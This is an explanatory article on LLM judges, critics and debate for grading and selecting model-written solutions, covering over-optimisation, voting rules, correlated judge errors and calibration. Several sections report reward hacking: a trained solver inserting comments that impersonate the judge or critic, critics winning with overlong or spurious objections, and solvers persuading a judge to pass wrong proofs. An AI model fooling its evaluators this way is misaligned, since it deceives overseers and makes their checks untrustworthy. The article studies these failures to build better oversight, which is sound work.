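A judge that grades ordinary solutions fairly well can still be bad at choosing the best one. Suppose a solver writes ten solutions, four correct and six wrong. The judge ranks the correct ones above five of the wrong ones, but it gives the top score to the sixth, which contains a persuasive mistake.

Now draw *n* solutions at random, allowing repeats, and keep the one with the highest score. This is best-of-*n* selection. If there are *N* solutions and rank 1 is the lowest score, the chance of keeping the solution with rank *r* is

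(r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ.

The correct solutions have ranks 6 to 9, so the chance of choosing one of them is 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ:

| Solutions drawn | Chance of choosing a correct one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

As the number of draws increases, the average score of the chosen solution keeps rising, but beyond three draws its accuracy falls. This is over-optimisation against a judge, also called reward hacking. Training can cause it too, since it makes all high-scoring solutions more common, including wrong ones that the judge mistakenly scores highly.

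The problem remains even when the judge reasons before it answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against reasoning judges learned to write misleading outputs that also scored well on Arena-Hard, a widely used chatbot benchmark.

### The Arcadia best-of-N experiment

In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research organisation, tested whether a critic and rebuttals reduce over-optimisation. For each problem, the team built a tree of possible debates:

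1. The solver writes 50 solutions.
2. The critic writes 50 critiques of each solution.
3. The solver writes 20 rebuttals to each critique.
4. The judge reads each branch and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. Its probability of "yes" is the branch's score.

The team then works backwards through the tree. If there are no rebuttals, it averages each solution's score over its critiques. To simulate a stronger critic, it gives more weight to the critiques that lower the score most, as if the critic had drawn *m* critiques and kept the most damaging. It then applies best-of-*n* selection to the solutions and records how often the chosen one is correct. Rebuttals add another layer of the same calculation.

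Selection imitates training because both shift the solver towards whatever the judge rewards. The team can vary *n* and *m* separately without generating new text, which a training run would not allow. The team considers the selection pressure strong enough to be informative because it raised the solver's win rate by more than 20 points, and because accuracy fell in some settings.

### A tree with two solutions

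A small version of the tree, with invented scores, shows how each round can change the choice. Suppose the solver has written both the repaired and the unrepaired divisibility proofs, and the critic has written two critiques of each.

| Proof | Judge alone | Weaker critique | Stronger critique | Average with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 0.80 | 0.70 ("line 1 skips a step") | 0.60 ("the claim fails at n = 1") | 0.65 |
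| Unrepaired | 0.85 | 0.70 ("line 3 is too brief") | 0.10 ("line 3 does not follow, since 2 × 6 = 12") | 0.40 |

The judge alone scores the unrepaired proof higher, so best-of-2 selection picks it 75% of the time. It picks the repaired proof only when both draws are that proof. Adding the critic reverses the scores, so selection then picks the repaired proof 75% of the time.

If the critic now draws two critiques and keeps the more damaging one, it uses the stronger critique 75% of the time. The repaired proof then scores 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.625, and the unrepaired one scores 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.25. The gap has grown, but the repaired proof still wins.

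A rebuttal matters if the judge believes a false objection. Suppose the n = 1 objection lowers the repaired proof's score to 0.05 instead of 0.60. Its average is then 0.375, below the unrepaired proof's 0.40, so the unrepaired proof wins. If the solver replies that 0 = 24 × 0 and the score rises to 0.75, the repaired proof's average becomes 0.725 and it wins.

But the solver can also defend the unrepaired proof. It could reply that n−1 and n+1 can never be 2 and 6, which is true but doesn't answer the objection. If this persuades the judge to raise the score from 0.10 to 0.80, the unrepaired proof averages 0.75 and wins. So a rebuttal helps only if the judge can tell a good reply from an evasive one.

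### What the Arcadia experiment found

The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver and critic and Qwen3.6-35B as judge. Its 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean). The team chose questions that Sonnet solved more than 5% but no more than 60% of the time, which left room for improvement.

With the judge alone, stronger selection lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench but raised it by about 20 points on ARC. Adding a critic stopped the decline on LiveCodeBench and reduced over-optimisation on the Lean theorems. Adding a rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC. On Lean, the rebuttal lowered accuracy while raising the solver's win rate, so the solver was convincing the judge to pass more wrong proofs. This may be because the judge could not run Lean and had to rely on the solver's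 claims about what each command does.

To check whether the gains came just from generating more text, Arcadia Alignment let the solver think for as many tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better than this extra thinking on LiveCodeBench and ARC, but worse on Lean.

Selecting more damaging critiques produced no clear gain in any domain, though the samples were too small to rule out a modest effect. Selection helped on five LiveCodeBench questions where the stronger critiques contained a numerical counterexample, and hurt on one question where no critique contained a working one.

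Choosing critiques by their effect on the judge can reward confident errors. In one published example, the problem is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. For two arms of length one, the solver's formula gives 6. The right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first end and then four on average to reach the other. A weak critique also calculated 6, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4 and called the solver's answer wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The stronger critique was right to reject the formula, but its own calculation was wrong and the judge did not catch the error.

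A follow-up comment on the study compares two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Using the same number of samples to find the most damaging critique added little, except on LiveCodeBench with rebuttals. A team with calls to spare therefore seems better off running several independent first critiques than searching for the harshest one.

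The experiment has several limits:

- Twenty-eight questions are few, and some of the small gains on LiveCodeBench were not statistically significant. A second set of 30 randomly chosen questions showed the same general trends.
- The judge answered in one word, without reasoning. Letting it reason on LiveCodeBench changed little except to raise accuracy when there was no critic.
- The solver and critic had no hidden reasoning. Critics often listed several faults, realised that they were not real, and only then found a genuine one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them.
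- The prompts forbade the critic to concede, which probably produced more false objections for a rebuttal to correct.
- Best-of-*n* selection works on one problem at a time, so it cannot show a solver learning a trick that fools the judge on every problem.

### Over-optimisation in real training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and the training never used the answer key.

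When the solver trained against the judge alone, its reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Training a critic alongside the solver kept the judge's verdicts much more accurate. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a team without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

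A rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge. The team then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Solver accuracy held up best with a critic and a rebuttal, less well with a critic alone, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, accuracy under the weakened judge was nearly the same as under the standard judge with one critique.

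The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, though they leave less room to explain a subtle error. The critic was also told to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the solver lost, and by late in training it rarely confirmed any. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and others in 2026 raised the solver's accuracy, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

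### How the results fit together

Elasky and colleagues tested grading by measuring how often the judge was right across ordinary solutions, while Arcadia Alignment tested selection by checking whether the highest-scoring solution to a problem was correct. A rebuttal that changes the scores of a few misleading solutions would barely affect the judge's overall accuracy, but it could determine whether the highest-scoring solution is correct.

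Rebuttals helped where selection pressure and a weak judge occurred together, with solutions optimised against a judge much weaker than the models arguing before it. Even then, they hurt on Lean. Selection pressure alone probably doesn't explain the benefit, because the standard judge in the DeepMind training was under such pressure and gained nothing from rebuttals. A weak judge alone isn't enough either, since Qwen3-4B, the weakest judge in the grading experiment, did slightly worse with them. The experiments are few and differ in other ways, so they are a reason to test one rebuttal but don't establish a rule.

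### Letting the judge ask the questions

In these debates, a critic can gain by misleading the judge. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) avoids this by having one model act as both critic and judge. In its method, Prover-Verifier Deliberation, the solver answers a multiple-choice question and divides its argument into three to five separate claims. The judge accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the least well-supported claim. After a challenge, the solver defends that claim or changes its answer, and the judge chooses again. If the judge has neither accepted nor rejected an answer after 12 turns, the attempt counts as a rejection.

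The table gives results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as solver. The first two rows use the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, and an answer counts as high-confidence only if the judge accepts it and the solver never changed it. The third row has no judge. Sonnet answers each question eight times, and an answer counts as high-confidence if all eight runs agree.

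| Method | Average calls | Share marked high-confidence | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | About 3 | 77% | 84.2% |
| Judge told to challenge by default | About 6 | 65% | 89.9% |
| Eight runs that all agree | 8 | 72% | 91.5% |

The study does not show that an extra challenge makes accepted answers more reliable. In one set of runs, more challenges seemed to raise accuracy but reduce the number of answers accepted. In another set, reported in an appendix and apparently using the same models, the standard version reached 93.5% and a version with at least one compulsory challenge reached 91.1%. The difference between the two versions is within the margin of error. Simple agreement between eight runs did slightly better than the six-call version on both accuracy and the share of answers accepted.

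The two methods do catch different mistakes. Answers that passed both were right 96.3% of the time, though only 54% of the questions qualified.

The main risk of combining the critic and judge roles is that a judge can only ask about what it understands. On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than the others (15.2% against 22.3%). Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it could not evaluate. With GPT-5.5 as solver and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, accepted answers were right 59.0% of the time and the others 31.0%. For a proof, a separate critic seems safer unless the judge has already shown that it can find errors in that field.

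Restarting after a rejection brings back the selection problem. If the judge accepts a wrong answer 20% of the time and the attempts are independent, it will accept at least one of six wrong answers 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74% of the time. In the appendix runs, retries raised the share of accepted answers from 54.5% to 79.8%, but the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 93.5% to 88.6%.

### What each round costs and when to stop

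If the solution already exists and the solver replies between attacks, *k* attack rounds need 2*k* calls: *k* by the critic, *k* − 1 by the solver and one by the judge. The amount of text the models read grows faster than the number of calls, because each speaker rereads the solution and all earlier speeches. With a 4,000-token solution and 500-token speeches, the models read 8,500 tokens in total for one round, 19,000 for two and 31,500 for three. Hidden reasoning adds more tokens.

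The number of calls multiplies when a team compares several solutions. Eight solutions with three critiques each need 24 critic calls and 24 judge calls, and one rebuttal per critique adds another 24. The full Arcadia tree took about 52,500 solver and critic calls per question, which cost around $500, plus about $3 for the judge. That budget suits research, and a team could learn most of what it needs from a much smaller tree.

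*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes an automatic stopping rule. After every round, a judge scores how closely the speakers agree. The rule adds up the evidence from these scores until it crosses an upper or lower limit. In the statistical test it borrows, due to Abraham Wald, these limits are

ln[(1−β)/α] and ln[β/(1−α)],

where α and β are the error rates the team is willing to accept. If both are 5%, the limits are about +2.9 and −2.9. The guarantee depends on assumptions that a debate may violate, since each speech depends on the earlier ones. Agreement is also the wrong target for grading, because a solver and critic can agree on a wrong proof.

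For grading, it makes more sense to stop when another speech is unlikely to change the ruling on an objection:

1. Run the critic once and check each objection separately. If none survives, stop and pass the solution.
2. If the objection check consistently upholds a fatal objection, stop and fail the solution.
3. If repeated rulings on an objection are split, for example with between a quarter and three quarters upholding it, let the solver reply once to that objection and rule again.
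4. If the rulings are still split, stop and send the solution to an expert.

A team should treat the quarter and three-quarter limits as starting points and adjust them using solutions that experts have marked. It should also check how often the solver's reply turns a correct ruling into a wrong one.

To test this for choosing between solutions, the team needs a set of problems with several marked solutions each. It can plot how often the chosen solution is correct against *n* for the judge alone, with one critique, and with a critique and a rebuttal. The test must go at least as high as the *n* the team plans to use, since accuracy may rise at first and then fall as *n* grows. A rebuttal is worth keeping only if it raises accuracy at that *n* by more than spending the same number of calls on additional first critiques would.

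## Choosing the judges and combining their verdicts

A team can ask several models to judge the same solution, or run one judge several times, and then combine the verdicts with a voting rule. The rule determines whether the panel is stricter or more lenient than its members. Whether the panel is more accurate depends on how often its members make different mistakes.

### Three voting rules

Suppose three judges each accept 20% of wrong solutions and reject 10% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, the voting rules give these results:

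| A solution passes if | Wrong solutions passed | Correct solutions failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one judge accepts it | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| Most judges accept it | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three judges accept it | 0.8% | 27.1% |

The last row comes from 0.2³ = 0.8% and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If the judges instead all make the same mistakes, every rule passes 20% of wrong solutions and fails 10% of correct ones, just as one judge would.

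If judges can only accept or reject, requiring unanimous acceptance is the same as failing a solution when any judge rejects it. The two rules differ once judges can also answer "unsure". Suppose three judges each independently reject 10% of correct solutions and are unsure about another 15%. Failing a solution only when a judge rejects it outright loses 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of correct solutions, while requiring unanimous acceptance loses 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

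Strict rules reject more correct proofs as the number of checks grows. DeepSeek's proof search runs 64 checks on each candidate proof. If a proof had to pass all 64, and each check wrongly rejected 1% of correct proofs independently, only 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% of correct proofs would pass. Allowing up to two rejections would raise that to 97%. But if a proof has a subtle fault that each check detects only 5% of the time, allowing two rejections would lower the chance of rejecting the proof from 96% to 63%.

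### Why a majority can miss what one judge finds

Majority voting makes a judge's usual verdict more common, so it catches obvious faults more reliably but misses subtle ones more often. If a judge detects a certain fault in 30% of its runs, a majority of five runs will detect it only 16% of the time, while at least one of the five will detect it 83% of the time.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on 300 expert-marked olympiad solutions. Adding runs hardly changed the judge's performance under majority voting, but steadily improved it when any reported error led to rejection. The paper's best method also splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts, much as OSVerify does. On 1,000 solutions, it cut GPT-5-mini's false acceptance rate from about 34% to 18% and raised its false rejection rate from 8% to 15%.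 Part of that gain comes from the splitting, so the voting rule alone has a smaller effect than these figures suggest.

Huang and colleagues then reread some of the apparent false rejections. Of 20 by GPT-5, nine pointed to critical errors that the human markers had missed, nine to minor errors, and two to no real error. Of 20 by the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 had no basis. With a strong judge, the strict rule may therefore produce fewer false rejections than it seems to, but with a weak one, the objections probably need to be checked.

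A team can also adjust how strict the check is by varying the number of runs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* passes a proof only if every run accepts it, and plots how many errors this rule catches and how many correct proofs it rejects as the number of runs increases.

### How much judges' errors overlap

Judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The study measured overlap by the effective number of judges,

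n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ],

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel was no better than its best single member, except for a 0.2-point difference on one dataset. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the effective number of independent judges was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

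Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how well newer models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Judges from different providers shared about as many errors as judges from the same provider.

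To estimate how this could affect a unanimous vote, suppose the three judges behave identically on 56% of solutions and independently on the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.56. With the error rates used earlier, requiring unanimity then passes about 11.6% of wrong solutions (0.56 × 20% + 0.44 × 0.8%) instead of 0.8%. It also fails 17.5% of correct solutions instead of 27.1%. The panel is still stricter than one judge, but much less reliable than the independent calculation suggests. Neither study used proofs, so a team should measure the correlation on its own solutions.

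Adding weaker models makes a panel more independent, but not always more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

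### Keeping the judge out of the solver's family

Models from one family often share training data and methods, so a related judge will probably be prone to the same false steps as the solver. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of questions with known answers. They measured how much a judge helps by its gain, the judge's precision minus the solver's base rate of correct answers. If 60% of a solver's answers are correct and 75% of those the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points.

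Gains were smallest when a model judged its own solutions and largest when the solver came from another family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept their own wrong solutions and those from models in the same family. Across pairs of models, judges accepted more wrong answers when the solver's solutions resembled those the judge would have written.

Lu and colleagues suggest that self-checking adds little partly because strong reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1% to 2% of older models' solutions. The errors left in Qwen3's solutions are therefore ones that its own checking tends to miss.

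These results are compatible with the finding that judges from different companies share most of their errors, because Kohli and Hossain et al. compared judges with each other, whereas Lu et al. compared judges with the solver. Together, the studies suggest that choosing a judge from outside the solver's family matters more than choosing judges from different families.

Evidence from code review weakly supports the same conclusion. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by a Claude model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. The records of the Claude reviews also lack the model's original output.

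The labelled sample can show directly which judges work well together. Suppose judge A passes 20 of 100 wrong solutions, and the team is considering two partners:

| Possible partner | Wrong solutions it passes alone | Wrong solutions that both it and A pass |
|---|---|---|
| B | 25 | 6 |
| C | 15 | 13 |

C is the better judge on its own, but B is the better partner for A under a unanimity rule, because B rejects 14 of the 20 wrong solutions that A accepts and C rejects only 7. The team should also count how many correct solutions each pair would reject.

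*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, describes a suitable design for testing whether a judge is too lenient towards its own mistakes. Six models judge wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model wrote each one. The analysis then compares how readily each model accepts its own errors with how readily it accepts the others' errors, adjusting for differences in how lenient the judges are overall and how convincing each model's errors are.

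### A two-of-three vote on research proofs

*TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote to grade model-written proofs of 398 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. GPT-5.5 judged each proof three times, and the proof passed if at least two verdicts were favourable. Because the same model gave all three verdicts, the vote can't catch errors that GPT-5.5 consistently misses. In part of the study, GPT-5.5 also wrote the proofs it judged.

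Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same proofs to see how much the results depended on the judge. The table shows how many theorems had at least one accepted proof in five attempts, for four ways of organising the solver's work.

| Solver's method | GPT-5.5 vote | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the whole proof and revising the plan | 101 | 103 |
| Searching a tree of smaller claims | 96 | 84 |
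| Splitting the theorem once into smaller claims | 93 | 96 |
| Discussion between solver and critic | 84 | 72 |

The top and bottom methods kept their ranks, but the middle two swapped places, and the discussion method lost a seventh of its successes. Opus 4.8 had been far more lenient than GPT-5.5 in AdvancedMathBench, but here it was stricter on two methods, so a judge's leniency on one set of proofs may not carry over to another.

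One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found them all correct. That is encouraging, but if a quarter of all accepted proofs were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain only correct ones about 6% of the time. Counting a theorem as proved if any of five attempts passes also raises the risk of accepting a wrong proof, as retries do in Prover-Verifier Deliberation.

### When changing the judge reverses the result

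The choice of judge can change whether criticism seems to help. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, January 2026), a critic checked whether a solver's steps supported its conclusion, without seeing the true answer. The solver then revised its work. Chang and Geng subtracted the number of correct answers the solver abandoned from the number of wrong answers it corrected.

Two judges, GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2, assessed identical responses. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, criticism produced a net gain of 30 correct answers when GPT-4o judged and a net loss of 11 when GPT-5.2 did. The share of correct answers that Claude seemed to abandon was 17.1% with GPT-4o as judge and 33.3% with GPT-5.2. Changing the judge moved three of the five models tested into a different behaviour category, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o stayed in the same one.

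Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge had hidden Claude's tendency to give in to criticism. That is plausible, but the disagreement alone shows only that at least one judge was often wrong. Finding out which one requires answers marked by people, which is another reason to run the critic's pilot test on expert-marked solutions. The solvers in this study are old, but the TCSAlgBench results show that the problem persists with newer models.

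### Viva La Vida: failed calls recorded as rejections

A voting rule can also fail because of ordinary software errors. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, October 2026) described a system that tried to solve an open problem about error-correcting codes. Two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the problem is to find what fraction of the bits a code can lose and still work. Earlier work had shown that a code can tolerate losing 3/5 of the bits but not 2/3.

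They ran the system three times, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in turn as solver. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Whenever the solver claimed a complete proof, all three models judged it, and it passed only if all three approved. If a judge's call failed or the program could not read its reply, the system recorded a rejection.

Twelve proofs went to the judges, and none was approved unanimously. Ten of the 36 reviews contained no judgment because the Claude judge's review had failed, eight times because the program could not read its reply and twice because of a connection error. Each failure was on a different proof, so ten of the twelve proofs could not have been approved even if their mathematics was correct. The runs finished normally, and nothing in the stored verdicts distinguished a software failure from a mathematical rejection.

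If a panel must be unanimous and a failed call counts as a rejection, the check can end up rejecting every solution. Even if only 5% of calls fail, a panel of three will reject 14% of correct solutions because of failed calls alone. A team should record a failed call separately as "no verdict", repeat it, and alert someone if it keeps failing. Before using the system, the team should also run a few solutions known to be correct through all of it, which would quickly reveal a check that rejects everything.

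The judges that worked sometimes disagreed. Gemini approved three proofs that GPT rejected, each claiming that the answer was exactly 2/3. A system with Gemini as its only judge would have announced a solution three times. Xu and colleagues conclude that using different models was essential. But no expert ruled on the three disputed proofs, so GPT's rejections have not been independently confirmed. The researchers also did not run one model repeatedly for comparison, and a second run of Gemini might have rejected the same proofs. Gemini had written ten of the twelve proofs, so it approved at least one of its own.

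The third problem was in the system's memory. After each attempt, a model extracted lemmas from the proof and its reviews and stored them for later use. Of the 93 lemmas added, 24 came from critiques of rejected proofs and lacked the context that explained them. For example, one reviewer had pointed out that an equation in a faulty proof gave 4/9 rather than 5/8. The model stored this correction as a standalone result, which a later solver could mistake for an established fact about the problem.

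The solvers did retrieve such lemmas, and 174 of the 1,469 answers from the library cited at least one lemma taken from a critique. This does not show that the lemmas did harm, and the 24 were not necessarily false. The other 69 also came from proofs that the judges had never approved. A team that stores objections for reuse should keep each one with the solution it criticises and record whether the objection check upheld it.

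The study covers one problem and only twelve judged proofs, and the researchers did not find out why the Claude judge kept failing. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence about other systems, but the software fault could occur in any system that combines these two rules.

### Hiding the final answer

FindTheFlaws showed that models find bad reasoning harder to spot when it ends in the right answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, using school and competition problems whose solutions had correct answers but flawed reasoning. They created four kinds of flaw: removing from the problem a fact that the solution still used, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or replacing the argument with a circular one.

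All nine models tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but they were much less reliable at judging solutions that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 recognised 51.6% of these as flawed, and the best judge, Claude Fable 5, recognised 83.4%. When the answer was also wrong, every model detected at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions.

In one example, a boy has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution gives the correct answer of 20 trucks, but its justification is an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" rather than an argument. GPT-6 Astra, the judge, gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it didn't contain, apparently having supplied the missing argument itself.

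Some apparent failures may be disagreements about standards. A solution with shuffled steps still contains all the right steps, and a strong reader may find a deleted step obvious. People were close to chance on deleted steps too. Overall, 195 people recruited online recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions and solved 80.8% of the problems, a much smaller gap than most models showed. But they worked only on the easier problems, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models'.

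Sun and colleagues also tested whether the right answer causes the leniency. They took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed to a rejection. Altering only the model's internal activations for the answer had a similar effect. This is good evidence that the answer influences the verdict. But the changed solutions contained a new error, the wrong answer, so the test doesn't show that a judge would find the flawed step if it couldn't see the answer.

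When a problem has a final answer, hiding it from the judge is still worth testing. The team can remove the last line, have the judge assess only the steps, and let a program compare the answer with the key, though a strong judge may work out the answer anyway. A proof usually has no separate answer to hide, but the team can test the judge with pairs like the two versions of the divisibility proof. A judge that gives both versions full marks is probably relying on the true conclusion.

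### Hiding the author and the critic's reputation

The judge should not know who wrote the solution. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that most judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's, whoever wrote it. That experiment used choices about stories, with a smaller follow-up on research proposals. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, then a person, then a language model, then an unknown source. They also preferred answers with a recent date but rarely mentioned the date in their reasons, so a judge's explanation will not reliably reveal such a bias.

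A file name can suggest to a judge who wrote a solution. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found a small preference for texts whose file names suggested a human author over a language model. Uninformative names often led to lower scores than either. A team should give all solutions the same kind of neutral name, because removing the label from only some of them could introduce a new bias. Neutral names do not hide a model's writing style, which is another reason to choose a judge from outside the solver's family.

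The same precautions make sense for the critic, although the labels in these experiments identified only who wrote the work being judged. Judges already tend to defer to critics, and a label such as "expert reviewer" could make that worse. The critic's tone might matter too. When Chang and Geng made the critic sound more authoritative, GPT-3.5 abandoned its correct answers more often, by 14.8 percentage points, without correcting any more of its wrong ones. But on arithmetic problems with misleading hints, the firm tone worked better than a polite one for every model. In both cases, the criticism went to the solver rather than to a judge.

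The simplest approach is to show each judge only the objections and their witnesses, not the critic's name, stated confidence or record on earlier solutions. Judges should not see each other's verdicts, because a copied verdict counts as another vote without adding new evidence.

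## Calibrating the score and setting a pass mark

When a judge has graded the same solution several times, the team has to decide how many rejections are enough to fail it. The simplest score is the share of runs that reject the solution, so a proof rejected in seven runs out of ten scores 0.7. That does not mean the proof has a 70% chance of being wrong, because a harsh judge might reject many correct proofs that often. The team has to compare scores with expert labels to learn how likely a solution with a given score is to be wrong.

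### A ten-solution example

Suppose a judge grades ten solutions ten times each, and experts mark five of them correct and five wrong. The Brier score measures how far the judge's scores are from the labels:

Brier score = average of (s − w)²

Here *s* is the share of rejections, and *w* is 1 for a wrong solution and 0 for a correct one. A perfect judge has a score of 0.

| Solution | Share of rejections | Expert label | Squared error |
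|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | Correct | 0.00 |
| B | 0.0 | Correct | 0.00 |
| C | 0.1 | Correct | 0.01 |
| D | 0.1 | Wrong | 0.81 |
| E | 0.3 | Correct | 0.09 |
| F | 0.4 | Wrong | 0.36 |
| G | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.25 |
| H | 0.8 | Correct | 0.64 |
| I | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.01 |
| J | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.01 |

The errors add up to 2.18, so the Brier score is 0.218. Scoring every solution 0.5 would give 0.25, so this judge is only slightly better than no judge. Two confident mistakes, D and H, account for two thirds of the total error.

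A reliability table groups solutions with similar scores and compares the average score with the share that are really wrong:

| Scores in group | Solutions | Average score | Share actually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 4 | 0.05 | 25% |
| 0.3–0.5 | 3 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 3 | 0.87 | 67% |

This judge seems too confident at both ends, although with so few solutions the gaps could be due to chance. Even a group of 20 solutions, five of them wrong, has a 95% margin of error of about ±19 points. A useful table therefore needs a few wide groups and at least a couple of hundred labelled solutions.

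Brier scores from different pools of solutions are not comparable. If only 5% of solutions are correct, a judge that gives every solution a 5% chance of being correct gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent even though the judge cannot tell any two solutions apart.

### Why more votes stop helping

Let *q* be the chance that the judge rejects a particular solution in one run. With *n* independent runs, the expected squared error is

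(q − w)² + q(1 − q)/n.

More runs shrink only the second term, which comes from sampling. If *q* is 0.1 for solution D, its expected error is 0.90 with one run, 0.82 with ten and 0.81 with a thousand. The extra runs estimate *q* more precisely, but the error can't fall below 0.81 because the judge rates D as correct when it is wrong.

Judge models repeat some mistakes from run to run. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 judged 48 incorrect proofs of two hard olympiad problems, all written by a weaker model, and passed seven. Taking a majority of five verdicts did not fix this, and neither did supplying a reference solution. Judges also consistently reject some correct proofs. Nie and colleagues ran a judge 16 times on each of 100 correct competition solutions, and it rejected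 at least two of them every time.

### Setting the mark under a false rejection limit

A pass mark only requires that wrong solutions tend to score higher than correct ones, so the scores don't have to be calibrated probabilities. In a screening project, the team decides what share of correct solutions it is willing to reject, then chooses the lowest mark that stays within that limit, because a lower mark fails more wrong solutions.

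In the ten-solution example, a team that must not fail any correct solution has to set the mark above 0.8, the score of H, which is correct. It then fails only I and J, two of the five wrong solutions. If the team can accept failing one of the five correct solutions, it can fail everything that scores 0.4 or more, including four of the five wrong ones.

The labelled sample needs some safety margin. If a mark fails exactly 5 of 100 labelled correct solutions, the true false rejection rate could easily be 7% or 8%. Nie and colleagues used a stricter rule from FactTest, an earlier method for testing factual claims. It chooses the mark so that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 10%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no more than one false rejection among 100 correct solutions would be

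0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 3.7%.

If the true failure rate for correct solutions were 5%, the chance of seeing no more than two failures in 100 would be 11.8%. So the pass mark may fail only one of the 100 correct solutions under a 5% limit, and five under a 10% limit. Plain voting could not reject a single wrong solution under the 5% limit in the test because two correct solutions had received 16 rejections out of 16. Any mark that rejected a wrong solution would also have failed those two, which is more than the limit allows.

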